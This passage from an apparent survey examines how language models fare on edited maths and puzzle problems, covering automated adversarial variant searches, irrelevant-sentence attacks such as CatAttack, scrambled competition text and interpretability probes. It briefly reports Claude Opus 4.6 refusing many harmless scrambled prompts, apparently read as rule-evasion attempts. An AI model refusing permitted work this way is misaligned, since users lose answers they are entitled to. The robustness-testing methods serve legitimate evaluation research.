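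The most direct sign of recall would be a model giving the original answer to the reversed question. One response correctly derived −1 as the hidden number, then stated that a number of feet cannot be negative and gave "100-|-1|=20". The arithmetic is wrong, and 20 was the answer to the original problem. Such cases are rare, with between 0.2% and 2.9% of answers to reversed problems matching the original answer across collections. The rate for GSM8K was 1.4%, slightly below the 1.8% for GSM-Symbolic, where the question still asks for the same quantity as the original. The rate reached 5.7% on a cruder version of the reversed problems that left the original question in the text, perhaps because models answered that question instead of the reversed one.

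### Olympiad problems with selected failures

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) includes tests of newer models on harder problems. It proposes a competition in which entrants try to predict, partly from a model's internal workings, whether it will still solve a problem correctly after the problem is edited. The appendix gives examples of accuracy before and after an edit, each for one model on one problem.

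| Model | Edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | A needed premise removed, so no solution exists | 100 | 10 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Expert edit that keeps the answer | 70 | 20 |
| Qwen3.5 | Same mathematics in another setting | 60 | 10 |
| GPT-5.2 | Rewording | 100 | 60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Typing errors | 60 | 30 |

(Accuracy in per cent.)

The fall from 70% to 20% for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, came from an edit that kept the answer and did not change the method. A mathematician rewrote the problem to exploit a convention or an unstated assumption. That may well make the problem harder to interpret, so its difficulty did not necessarily stay the same. Only the edit that removes a premise requires a different response, which is to recognise that the problem has no solution.

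Štefánik and colleagues chose these figures as examples, so the figures show that large drops exist but not how common they are. If each figure comes from ten attempts, as the round percentages suggest, the difference between 70% and 20% has a p-value of about 0.07 on Fisher's exact test, before adjusting for the selection. The fall from 100% to 10% is too large to be chance.

For variants with new numbers, a short program attached to each template calculates the answer. The program that the organisers print can return a wrong answer, because it expresses a length in a triangle as a fraction but tries only denominators below 1,000. With BC = 101, CA = 127 and AB = 37, which satisfy the template's conditions, the exact denominator is 4,149,246, so the program would return a different fraction and a model that solved the problem correctly would be marked wrong. This does not affect the examples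 in the table, because none of them was made by redrawing the numbers.

### Answers without the evidence for them

Linguistics olympiad puzzles can also be used to test for recall. In a Rosetta Stone puzzle, the solver gets sentences in an unfamiliar language with their translations, works out the rules, and translates new sentences. In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) took 53 such puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad and deleted one example from each. In a puzzle about Pali, only the third example contains *hoti*, meaning "is", and two of the questions need that word. Without that example, a solver who relies on the puzzle alone should say that those two questions cannot be answered.

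The prompt told three models to abstain in such cases, but they rarely did. Over 106 shortened puzzles, GPT-5.4 never abstained because of a deletion, and Gemini 3 Flash did so twice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 21 times, but about as often after a random deletion as after one chosen to remove needed information. For 21 of the 53 puzzles, Gemini had judged a shortened version unsolvable but scored at least as well on it as on the original.

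An unchanged score after a deletion is weaker evidence of recall than it seems. A deletion usually affects only some of a puzzle's questions, so a model can keep its score by answering the others, or by failing the affected questions both times. Gemini's score rose on seven of the 21 puzzles, including from 70% to 90% on the Cherokee puzzle. Losing information should help neither a model that remembers the answers nor one that works them out, so these gains look like variation between runs. Each model attempted each version only once.

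A model could also answer an affected question correctly by recalling the published puzzle, using Pali learned elsewhere, or guessing the missing word from the rest of the sentence. Majmudar and Filatova do not claim to separate these explanations. They used the olympiad's official answers as the key and counted a question as unanswerable if a deletion removed a needed word that appeared in no other example. That rule misses words that a solver could build from parts seen elsewhere. When they asked the models to judge the 46 puzzles with targeted deletions, Gemini classified 33 as unsolvable and GPT-5.4 only 23.

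### Proofs that nobody had written

All of these tests start from a published problem and look for traces of its solution, whereas an open problem has no solution to recall. One such problem was the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991 and which limits how long waves can stay strongly focused. Mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. According to *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews, an OpenAI model produced a proof for every dimension on October 18, 2026. A version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, followed the next day. The proof's main idea was a newly constructed differential equation.

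Earlier that month, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* had already presented a broad range of results from an internal model on open problems, many of them with Lean proofs. Other researchers have since built on these results. *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) cites examples including two independent efforts that extended a new bound on the complexity of matrix multiplication from the complex numbers to other number systems.

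A system that could only replay known solutions could not have produced these proofs. The Lean check matters because the typical failure on an edited problem is a step that no longer applies, and Lean rejects a proof that contains one. Human mathematicians also recombine familiar techniques, and choosing techniques that fit a new problem is much of what people mean by mathematical reasoning. So even if the model recombined familiar techniques, that would not show it was only pattern matching.

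A model may have had help even when no solution has been published. Scientific American reports a dispute over another OpenAI proof, which shows that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can predict infinite speeds. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that the company took up the problem after learning that Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge were using a specific method on a related one. OpenAI denies this. Even if the allegation is true, knowing about a promising method is very different from having a finished proof to copy.

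The proofs say little about whether a model reliably notices an edit. A laboratory can try a problem many times and keep the attempt that passes the check. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, 500 independent attempts would produce at least one proof with a probability of

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

A benchmark of variants usually counts every attempt, so the same model would score 1%. The published catalogue of results does not give the number of failed attempts. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of the early October results, notes that some of the ones without Lean proofs could have problems.

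An open problem also lacks the particular difficulty of a variant, because the model knows no solution that it could apply by mistake. A test closer to these variants would take a recently proved theorem, change one condition so that the theorem becomes false, and ask the model to prove or refute the altered statement in Lean. Lean would reject the old proof, but a model that noticed the change could look for a counterexample.

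## Automated search for variants that models get wrong

People wrote or chose most of the edits to famous puzzles and competition problems by hand, so each collection has at most a few hundred variants. A program can write thousands, test a model on each, and keep those the model gets wrong. This can find failures that a small random sample would miss. But a long enough search will find some failure in almost any model, so readers need to know how many variants the program tried in order to judge the result.

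The basic search repeats five steps:

1. Represent the problem in a form that a program can edit, such as a template or a short program that calculates the answer.
2. Propose an edit, such as new numbers or an extra sentence.
3. Recalculate the answer, or check that the edit leaves it unchanged.
4. Put the variant to the model.
5. Keep the variant if the model gets it wrong. Otherwise propose another edit, until the allowed number of tries runs out.

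### Numbers edited in a syntax tree

In *Adversarial Math Word Problem Generation*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) wanted to help teachers set homework that chatbots cannot do. They had GPT-4 write a short Python program to solve each problem, then converted the program into a syntax tree. The tree's leaves are the problem's numbers, and each node above them is an operation that combines the values below it. Software can then replace the numbers and use the tree to compute the new answer and every intermediate result.

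If a class has 6 boys and half as many girls, changing the 6 to a 5 produces two and a half girls. To help keep the problems sensible, Xie and colleagues required every positive value in the tree, including intermediate results, to stay positive, every whole number to stay whole, and every fraction between 0 and 1 to stay in that range.

They also set three levels of limits on the new numbers. M1 allows almost any size. M2 keeps the number of digits the same, except that a one-digit number can become a two-digit one. M3 keeps numbers close to their original size and about as round, since 150,000 is easier to work with than 172,568. In one problem, Mary spends her full credit at a shop and makes two payments, and the question is how much she still owes.

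| Version | Credit | First payment | Second payment | Still owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $100 | $15 | $23 | $62 |
| M3 | $80 | $12 | $19 | $49 |
| M2 | $432 | $91 | $76 | $265 |
| M1 | $56,347 | $54,731 | $1,566 | $50 |

The researchers took 100 problems from GSM8K and 100 from MultiArith, a collection of easier worksheet problems, and made 100 variants of each problem at each level. Their main measure is the attack success rate, the share of originally solved problems for which the search finds at least one variant that the model gets wrong. GPT-3.5, for example, solved 91 of the GSM8K originals, and it solved all 100 M3 variants for 52 of the problems. Its attack success rate was therefore

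(91 − 52) / 91 ≈ 43%.

The rate on MultiArith was 24%. With M1, the rate was 100% for all nine models on both collections, but large numbers make the arithmetic harder, so M3 is the fairer test. Three people checked M3 variants of 30 problems that GPT-3.5 had failed. They agreed that the answers were correct and mostly judged the variants coherent and about as difficult as the originals.

Xie and colleagues suggest that the models rely on patterns learned from training data, which new numbers disrupt, and that some models may have seen the test problems. Their average accuracy figures for GPT-3.5 give this little support.

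### What a hundred tries will find

Suppose that a model gets a share e of a problem's variants wrong, and that its errors are independent of one another. The probability that k tries find at least one error is

1 − (1 − e)ᵏ.

With e = 1% and k = 100, this is 63%, so a model that is right 99% of the time would have a 63% attack success rate even if its errors were random. The same calculation applies to mistakes in the answer key. If a random 1% of the recalculated answers were wrong, a perfect model would lose one percentage point of average accuracy, but the search would record a failure on 63% of the problems.

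A model's average accuracy and worst-case accuracy can thus differ greatly. The next table compares them for the M3 variants, assuming that the published share of wrong variants covers both collections, which the paper does not specify.

| Model | Originals solved | Variants solved, on average | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath 70B | 98.5 | 92.1 | 31.1 |
| MetaMath 7B | 97.5 | 84.8 | 48.5 |
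| GPT-3.5 | 94.0 | 93.1 | 33.3 |
| WizardMath 13B | 89.0 | 79.0 | 82.6 |
| Vicuna 13B | 68.0 | 49.7 | 97.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 33.0 | 29.5 | 100 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.0 | 21.7 | 100 |

(Percentages.)

Llama 3 8B did slightly better on the variants than on the originals, but its attack success rate was 100% because it solved so few problems that it was bound to fail at least once in a hundred tries. GPT-3.5's average accuracy hardly changed either. New numbers lowered the average accuracy of the two MetaMath models, WizardMath and Vicuna by between 6 and 18 points each. Three of these four models had special training in mathematics, and memorised problems may explain part of their loss.

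The number of tries also complicates the paper's comparison with an earlier method, which reworded problems instead of changing their numbers. Xie and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 77% for their method and 12% for the rewordings. But they could try 100 variants of each problem, while the earlier collection has 300 rewordings of 214 problems, or about 1.4 each.

### Signs of a systematic weakness

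The formula can also help to detect errors that are not random. GPT-3.5 got 6.9% of the M3 variants wrong. If that rate had been the same for every problem, 100 tries per problem would have found an error in 99.9% of the problems, but they found one in only about 37%. The errors must therefore have been concentrated in those problems, where GPT-3.5 failed nearly a fifth of the variants on average.

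Transfer to another model is a second sign. Xie and colleagues first tested GPT-4 on 100 variants of each of 50 problems, which took 5,000 queries, cost $29.30 and gave an attack success rate of 10%, or about five problems. Testing GPT-4 only on variants that GPT-3.5 had failed gave the same rate with 456 queries, for $2.80. The two models' failures may therefore have something in common, though 456 randomly chosen variants would have been a useful control. Failures did not transfer equally well between all models. All nine models shared 9% of their failures on M3, compared with 83% on M1, where huge numbers gave every model the same difficulty.

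A third sign is a feature that predicts which new variants a model will get wrong. The researchers described 20,000 M3 variants by 51 features and fitted a regression to each model's results. Most models did worse on problems with more operations, and division was often particularly hard. The effect of answer size varied by model. MetaMath 7B did worst on answers above 2,048, while GPT-3.5 showed no such weakness. For GPT-3.5, the number of operations had the strongest negative effect of the features the paper lists. Small errors accumulating over many steps would explain this at least as well as the model lacking a method, but the finding doesn't explain why some problems were so much worse than others.

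### One new version of each problem

In *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) automated the writing of templates, which people had written by hand for GSM-Symbolic. Their program starts with a problem that GPT-OSS-120B has solved. One such problem asks how many clips Natalia sells altogether if she sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May.

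GPT-OSS first writes a formula for the answer. Here it is

April sales + April sales / divisor,

with April sales of 48 and a divisor of 2. The program checks that this gives the known answer, 72. GPT-OSS then lists which numbers can change and within what limits, and proposes new ones, in this case 30 and 5. Ordinary code puts them into the formula to get the new answer, 36.

The last step is to change the text. A divisor of 5 has to appear as "a fifth as many", because "5 clips in May" would be a different problem. A quantity can also appear twice, as when a text says that some chairs hold two people each and later repeats that the rest each had two. GPT-OSS therefore lists every phrase that has to change, and code makes the replacements. A final audit discards variants whose text and formula seem inconsistent.

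Barker and colleagues call this an attack, but their program does not search for failures. It generates another variant when one is invalid, but not when a model solves it, and the final collection has one variant of each problem. The results therefore describe average accuracy on these variants.

| Collection | Variants kept | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
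| GSM8K | 732 of 1,885 | 87.8 | 80.6 | 74.2 |
| MAWPS | 1,597 of 1,700 | 98.8 | 96.6 | 98.2 |
| MultiArith | 570 of 593 | 100 | 98.2 | 98.4 |

(Accuracy on the variants, in per cent. MAWPS is another collection of short word problems.)

The researchers measure each drop from 100% because GPT-OSS had solved all of the originals, but DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma had not. On GSM8K, the reported drops are 12.2 points for GPT-OSS, 19.4 for DeepSeek-R1 and 25.8 for Gemma. Gemma solved 1,627 of the 2,000 GSM8K problems in the first round, so it solved at most 86% of the 1,885 that GPT-OSS solved. If the 732 problems that the program kept were typical of those 1,885, Gemma's true drop was at most about 12 points and, by the same reasoning, DeepSeek-R1's was at most about 7. On MAWPS, DeepSeek-R1 probably did better on the variants than on the originals, although the paper lists a drop of 3.4 points.

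GPT-OSS's own drop is also inflated, because the researchers selected problems that it had solved in a single attempt, some of them probably by luck. In the extreme case, if all its errors on the original problems (5.75%) were random, it would miss 5.75% of the selected problems on a second attempt with nothing changed, which is nearly half of its drop. Asking the original questions again would have shown how much of the drop came from the new numbers.

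Faulty variants could account for some of the rest. The rewriting often went wrong on the longer GSM8K problems, where the checks rejected more than 60% of the candidates, and some errors may have passed the checks. Barker and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that some failures may come from answers that were cut off or that their program could not read. Counting the variants that all three models missed, and having a person check each one, would help to show which failures came from faulty problems rather than poor reasoning. The near-perfect scores on the other two collections suggest that changing only the numbers in a short problem has little effect on these models' accuracy.

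### LPDS and harder instances of a template

Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS* (logic-preserving difficulty scaling), searched within existing templates for the instances that a given model was most likely to get wrong. They used 100 templates each from GSM-Symbolic and from two collections of problems in finance and engineering. They tested seven open models from the Llama, Qwen and Phi families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

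Their search does not simply keep wrong answers. It gives each instance a difficulty score, so that it can move towards harder instances even while the model is still getting them right. To calculate the score, the researchers collect up to 200 correct solutions to other instances of the same template. They record the network's internal activity while it writes each solution and average this into one list of numbers. If h is the list for a new solution, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the lists for the correct ones, the score is

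(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ).

The score is a Mahalanobis distance, which is large when the new solution differs from the correct ones in ways that they rarely differ from one another. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM-Symbolic, a wrong solution scored higher than a correct solution from the same template about 80% of the time. A common measure of how improbable the model's text is under the model itself did no better than chance.

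The search then runs as follows:

1. Start with one instance and its score.
2. Make new instances by changing one name, number or other detail at a time, and add some random ones.
3. Estimate their difficulty cheaply from the problem text, without running the whole model.
4. Choose 16 candidates for each instance being extended, most of them by this estimate and the rest at random.
5. Have the model solve these, and calculate their full scores.
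6. Keep the 16 highest-scoring instances found so far, and extend those next.

After 15 rounds, the search has tried up to 15 × 16 × 16 = 3,840 instances of a template. With that many tries, even a model that errs on one instance in a thousand would be 98% likely to fail at least once. Finding a failure therefore means very little, so the researchers compared their search with an equal number of random instances.

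Llama-3.2-3B's average accuracy on all the GSM-Symbolic instances that the search tried was 17.6% below its accuracy on the GSM8K originals, compared with 9.7% below for random instances. For Qwen-2.5-72B, the figures were 9.0% and 2.2%. Llama-3.1-70B was the most robust, with a drop of 2.3% under the search. The instances with the top 5% of scores were much harder: Llama-3.1-70B solved 42% of them and Llama-3.1-8B only 11%.

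These last figures partly follow from the method, because the score comes from the same solution that the researchers then mark as right or wrong, and a solution with a mistake will usually look less like the correct ones. The score therefore measures how unusual the model's solution was, and cannot by itself show that the problem was difficult. Because the models always chose the most probable next token, asking the same question again would tend to produce the same mistake. A better check would be to change an irrelevant name in each hard instance, or give the instance to another model, and see whether the failure recurs.

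The comparison with random instances is more convincing. The search follows the scores from one instance to its neighbours, which would not lead to so many more failures if they were scattered at random. Failures must therefore cluster around some values or words. Mondorf and colleagues report mostly small arithmetic errors in the solutions at medium scores and more serious departures from the method at high ones, but they do not identify which features of the problems cause the errors. Larger numbers are an obvious candidate, since the search could choose the largest values that a template allows.

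The researchers also trained Llama-3.1-8B on instances that it had failed. Its accuracy on a general test set rose from 69% to 73% after training on the lowest-scoring failures and to 83% after training on the highest-scoring ones. The version trained on the highest-scoring failures also solved 86% of the hardest test instances, all of which the original model had failed. The test instances came from the same templates as the training instances, so the model may have learned to solve those kinds of problem, and the result does not show that it would do better on new kinds. Other researchers have extended the idea to adversarial self-play, in which one model learns to write problems that another fails.

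### Unrelated sentences found on a cheaper model

A search can also add text to a problem without changing the problem itself. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) did this in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* with a method called CatAttack. One model proposed additions to a mathematics problem, a second tried to solve the modified problem, and a third judged whether the answer was still correct. If it was, the first model revised its addition, up to 20 times.

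Running this loop on a reasoning model would have been slow and expensive, so the researchers used the conventional model DeepSeek V3 instead. Of 1,618 problems V3 had solved, the search found an apparent failure for 574, or 35%. They then gave those variants to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which got 114 of them wrong, or 20%.

People checked the 114 variants that R1 had failed. Only 60% still meant the same as the original problem, and R1's answer was wrong on about 80% of those, which leaves roughly 55 true failures. The search had been rewarding changes to the problem itself as well as additions that misled the model.

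From the successful variants, the researchers picked three sentences that they could attach to any problem: general advice about saving money, a fact about cats, and a question that suggested a wrong answer. They tried these on 225 problems. This is a better test than the original search because nobody had chosen a sentence to suit each problem. R1's error rate was 1.5% without the sentences. At least one of the three sentences produced an error 4.5% of the time, which Rajeev and colleagues report as a threefold increase.

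That comparison gives the sentences three chances to cause an error. If the 1.5% is the rate for a single attempt, as the description suggests, three attempts with nothing added would produce at least one error

1 − 0.985³ ≈ 4.4%

of the time. The threefold increase is therefore about what chance would produce. The results for single sentences are more informative. The misleading question doubled R1's error rate, and the advice about saving raised it by a factor of 1.7. The summary of the paper states that the fact about cats more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer, but the detailed results seem to show no increase for R1 and an increase of about a quarter for a smaller model trained on its outputs.

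The advice about saving also shows why an added sentence may not be as irrelevant as it looks. In the example, Kim spends $25,000 to open a shop, has expenses of $1,500 a month and recovers the cost in ten months, so her monthly revenue is $4,000. The added sentence recommends always saving at least 20% of earnings. With it, the model answered $4,625, which is exactly what Kim would need if she put aside a fifth of her profit each month:

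1,500 + 2,500 / 0.8 = 4,625.

The model had evidently treated the advice as a condition and calculated correctly from it. The discounts and smaller kiwis caused the same kind of error, and the objection about relevance applies here too.

The printed example of the misleading question has a different problem, because the paper marks as wrong an answer that is correct for the problem as printed. Jim and Bob weigh 200 pounds together, and subtracting three times Jim's weight from Bob's leaves a quarter of Bob's weight. Jim therefore weighs a quarter as much as Bob, and Bob weighs 160 pounds. The paper lists 171.43 as the answer before the sentence was added and 160 as the wrong answer afterwards, so the added sentence seems to have corrected the model. One example is weak evidence about the rest, but it is another reason to check the failures that a search keeps.

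### Scrambled competition problems

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) applies the same 13 transformations to the text of every problem from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. It does not search for variants that a model gets wrong, so repeated tries do not inflate the results.

One transformation puts "not not" in front of numbers and adjectives, and another swaps words for their opposites. Others reverse the order of the letters or words, mix two problems together, or write the text in a grid to be read in a zigzag. None of them changes the mathematics or the answer. The prompt includes the rule and an instruction to recover the original problem before solving it, except for the double negatives, which need no explanation.

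On average, accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The open models did much worse, with drops of 47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nemotron-7B. Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 52%, but mainly because it refused to answer many of the prompts. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters flagged the scrambled text as an attempt to get around its rules. Refusals are scored as wrong answers, so most of this drop is not evidence about how well Claude solves the problems.

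The open models' failures could come from decoding or from reasoning. A model reads text in pieces that are often whole words, so reversed or separated letters are unfamiliar input. Small reading errors add up, so a model that misreads 0.2% of characters will recover a 300-character problem perfectly only about 55% of the time. It can often correct a wrong letter from the rest of the word, but not a wrong digit.

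The results suggest that decoding accounts for much of the difficulty. All the models did relatively well when the changes affected whole words, but Qwen3-30B and a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored zero on tasks that separated words into letters. The direction of the text also affected accuracy. On the 2024 problems, Gemini solved 99% when the zigzag ran horizontally and 65% when it ran vertically, while Qwen3 solved 16% and about 1%. The mathematics was identical in both versions, so the difference must have come from recovering the text or from the effects of doing so.

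One such effect is that decoding fills the working with text before the model starts on the mathematics. Golikov and colleagues tested this separately by giving models several ordinary problems in one prompt and grading only the last. Accuracy on that problem fell for all the open models, which ranged from 7 to 120 billion parameters. In the middle and later layers of some of these models, 10% to 16.5% of attention still went to the earlier problems while the model worked on the last. Interference from earlier working is therefore a plausible cause of the errors, though the measurement does not show that this attention produced them.

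The limit on answer length may also have contributed. The researchers counted answers that reached 32,000 tokens as failures. On problems written around the edge of a rectangle, Nemotron-7B wrote 27,000 tokens on average and solved none.

The test with several problems shows that long working can reduce accuracy even when there is nothing to decode, but it doesn't measure how often the models failed to recover the scrambled text. A more direct control would ask a model only to write out the original problem, then give it that text in a new conversation. If the model solved the problem there, that would show it could do the mathematics. Decoding failures still matter, because following an explicit rule is also a kind of reasoning, but they are weak evidence about whether the model has a method for solving the original competition problem.

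### Average and worst-case accuracy

A model that answers nine out of ten wordings of a question correctly can receive three different scores for it. Its average is 90%, it passes if one correct answer is enough, and it fails if every answer has to be correct. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports the average and the share of questions that a model answers correctly in at least one wording. It does so for six collections of questions, including 902 questions from GSM8K, each with at least five wordings. A search for failures corresponds to the third score, since a single wrong answer counts as a failure.

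For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) started from easy questions that some model had got wrong and built a test of 544 prompts, arranged in families of four related ones. They chose questions that are simple to explain and solve, and on which a leading model's failure would be surprising. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them.

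The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, over repeated tries and related prompts, their average fell to 85.8%. But each of the five succeeded at least once in four tries in every family.

The lower score is close to what random errors would produce. A model with a 97% chance of success on each of four independent tries will succeed on all four 0.97⁴ ≈ 89% of the time. The fall from about 97% to 86% is therefore weak evidence that particular questions defeat these models systematically. The models also succeeded in every family, so they probably had some method for each kind of question. Whatever their cause, occasional failures matter to a user who needs the right answer every time, and the consistency score measures them better than the average does.

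As with the trivialised puzzles, the questions were chosen because some model had failed them, so the scores are a limited measure of performance on easy questions in general and may be biased against the models whose failures were used. Most of the remaining errors also have little to do with the reasoning problems in the other studies, since 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. Extra reasoning helped much less with questions about visual perception than with questions about text and symbols.

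## Evidence from inside the network and from training

Accuracy alone cannot show whether a model that miscounts the sisters of Alice's brother lacks a method or fails to use one. Rewording the question may not settle this, because it gives the model new text to match against its training data. Researchers with access to a network's internal values can instead keep the text fixed and change the computation. If a change that carries no information about the answer corrects the answer, the model probably had most of the method already. Researchers can also control what a model trains on, then test what it learned.

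### Copying activity between runs

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has a list of numbers, often several thousand, called its activations. Each layer has two parts that update this list. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP transforms each token's numbers separately.

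Activation patching copies some of a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a question, from one run into another. *Lost in Reordering* (2026) applies this method to edited questions in Hindi and Malayalam, using three runs. In the clean run, the model reads the original question and answers correctly. In the perturbed run, it reads the edited version. In the patched run, it reads the edited version again, but the researcher replaces some of its activations with those from the clean run. If this restores the correct answer, the replaced activations affect whether the model answers correctly. Repeating the test at each layer shows where in the network they have this effect.

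### Small edits and flipped answers

Han, Rizk and Santosh's *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) applied patching to failures on 677 pairs of GSM8K problems, each an original and a variant. The variant changed the names in 341 pairs and the format of the numbers in the other 336, such as "5 dollars" for "$5". An answer counted as flipped if the model solved the original but not the variant.

| Model | Flips, new names | Flips, new number format | Flips, all pairs | Failures that patching repaired |
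|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3 | 63.1 | 45.1 | 3 of 60 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5 | 43.8 | 33.5 | 43 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2 | 39.6 | 28.8 | 0 of 60 |

(Flips as a percentage of pairs.)

These rates are surprisingly high for such slight edits. They include only changes from right to wrong, and a model that answers inconsistently will also change some answers from wrong to right. That may be why Mirzadeh and colleagues found that new names barely changed average scores. The rates for number formats may also include marking errors. A model given "5 dollars" might write its answer as "18 dollars", which a strict marking program could reject.

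Han and colleagues used the logit lens to find where the two runs diverged. This method turns the activations at a middle layer into a prediction of the next token, as if the network ended there. They recorded the first layer at which the original and the variant led to different predictions. On average, flipped pairs diverged earlier than the others in all three models, at layer 9.1 versus 11.6 in Mistral (32 layers), 13.0 versus 14.7 in Llama (32 layers), and 17.2 versus 19.5 in Qwen (28 layers).

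After that point, the difference between the runs tended to keep growing in flipped pairs. In Mistral, it was about 1.7 times as large as in stable pairs at layer 4 and 9.9 times as large at the last layer. Some of this growth comes from how the pairs were selected, because runs that end in different answers have to differ at the end. Neither measure predicted flips well. The better one scored at most 0.679, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

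Patching worked on most of Llama's failures and almost none of Mistral's or Qwen's. The researchers call Llama's failures localized and Mistral's distributed. They call Qwen's entangled because the MLP parts seemed to matter more than attention. They then tried two repairs that did not copy anything from the original problem's run. The first added an average correction to the activations, calculated from the differences between originals and variants on 100 calibration samples. It repaired 12.2% of Llama's flips, 7.2% of Qwen's and 5.2% of Mistral's. The second, retraining a few layers, did about as well.

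### What a successful repair shows

The 43 repairs in Llama are weaker evidence than they seem that the model had a method it failed to use. The original and the variant have the same answer, so the activations from the clean run may already contain that answer, or a plan that leads to it. Copying them into the variant run can therefore give the model the answer. In that case, the repair shows where the two runs differed, but not that the model could have solved the variant by itself.

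The average correction avoids this problem, since it contains nothing about the answer to any particular question. But a model that is close to the right answer may reach it after almost any disturbance. Han and colleagues also switched off one part of one layer at a time. For 27 of 60 failures in Mistral, there was at least one layer where switching off attention repaired the answer, and for 29 of 60 in Qwen, there was at least one where switching off the MLP did. This method allows many tries per problem. If each of 32 removals had an independent 2% chance of producing the right answer, at least one would succeed 48% of the time. In Llama, there were on average almost six layers per failure where switching off attention repaired the answer, which suggests that the answers were nearly right more than that there was a fault in one place.

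These repairs were not compared with random changes of the same size. Qu and Gomes made that comparison when they looked for the cause of failures on distractor clauses inside Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers. They first copied activations from a problem with a neutral clause, which the model had solved, into the same problem with a distractor, which it had failed. Copying the activations for the question's text fully restored the probability of the right answer up to layer 22, but had only a tenth of that effect by layer 36. The damage therefore happened between those layers. On ordinary problems, the model seems to determine which operations to use in this same range of layers. It brings in the specific numbers later, at about layer 40.

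Attention is made up of units called heads, each of which reads from earlier tokens in its own way. In the damaged layers, Qu and Gomes found 134 heads that read the distractor clause and pushed the model away from using it. Doubling the output of these heads repaired 51% of the failures, compared with 19% when they doubled a similar number of random heads from other layers.

Doubling a head's output adds no information about kiwis or discounts, so the 32-point difference is good evidence that the model could plan the right operations on many of these problems and that the distractor had disrupted the plan. The 19% is also informative because it exceeds every repair rate from the average correction in *Fragile Reasoning*. The models and edits differ, but that paper's rates of 5% to 12% provide little evidence without a random control.

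The 51% repair rate might be lower on new problems, because the researchers chose the heads by studying failures from the same collection they later repaired. Doubling the heads that pushed the model towards the distractor also repaired 33%, so the labels don't fully describe what the heads do. When the researchers switched off both sets, the model solved 2% of the ordinary problems it had previously solved, compared with 98% when they switched off as many random heads. Of the new failures they sampled, 91% involved wrong or missing operations.

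Even a clean repair could restore a memorised procedure rather than a general method, since a distractor can disrupt either. To tell which one was restored, researchers would have to repair failures on problems that are longer or less familiar than those in the training data.

### A direction between reasoning and recall

A token's activations can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If the points for two kinds of question lie in different regions, the line from the centre of one region to the centre of the other defines a direction. Moving a point in that direction may make the model process one kind of question more like the other.

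Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for such a direction in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their reasoning questions included GSM8K, and their recall questions included a collection about facts such as capital cities. GPT-4o sorted a third collection, MMLU-Pro, into the two groups. At each layer, the researchers calculated

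r = average activations for reasoning questions − average activations for recall questions,

using the last token of each question, just before the model answers. They could then shift the activations h by a chosen amount α:

h′ = h + αr.

A positive α moves the model towards its usual state for reasoning questions, and a negative α towards its usual state for recall. The table shows accuracy on reasoning questions before and after a positive shift.

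| Model | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after | MMLU-Pro reasoning, before | MMLU-Pro reasoning, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 49.0 | 53.1 | 24.2 | 33.5 |
| Gemma2-9B | 61.9 | 63.5 | 29.2 | 44.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.1 | 36.2 | 20.8 | 21.7 |
| OLMo2-7B | 11.5 | 12.3 | 11.3 | 16.5 |

(Accuracy in per cent.)

The researchers chose the sign of α according to the type of question, so the model did not have to recognise the type itself. This comes close to testing the failed-recognition account, and on GSM8K it raised scores by between 0.8 and 4.1 points. If these models had a sound method for most of the problems they failed and were only in the wrong state to use it, the gain should have been much larger. The gains on MMLU-Pro were bigger for three of the four models.

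They also collected 184 questions that Llama3-8B had answered wrongly and for which its internal state did not match GPT-4o's label. When they shifted it towards the label, the model answered 21% correctly. One question was how fast a sound wave travels if its frequency is four times as high. The model had divided the speed by four, but after a shift towards recall it correctly answered that the speed does not depend on frequency. Since all 184 original answers were wrong, the shift could not lower the score, and guessing among ten options would get about 10% right. A random shift of the same size would have been a useful control here too.

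The result most relevant to variants is that a negative shift lowered accuracy more on GSM-Symbolic's refilled problems than on the GSM8K originals. A mild negative shift slightly raised accuracy on the originals. Hong and colleagues suggest that the models had seen some of the originals and answered them partly from memory, which would not help with new numbers. But the refilled problems also tend to have larger numbers, and any disturbance may reduce accuracy more when the arithmetic is harder.

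### Does one fixed direction suffice?

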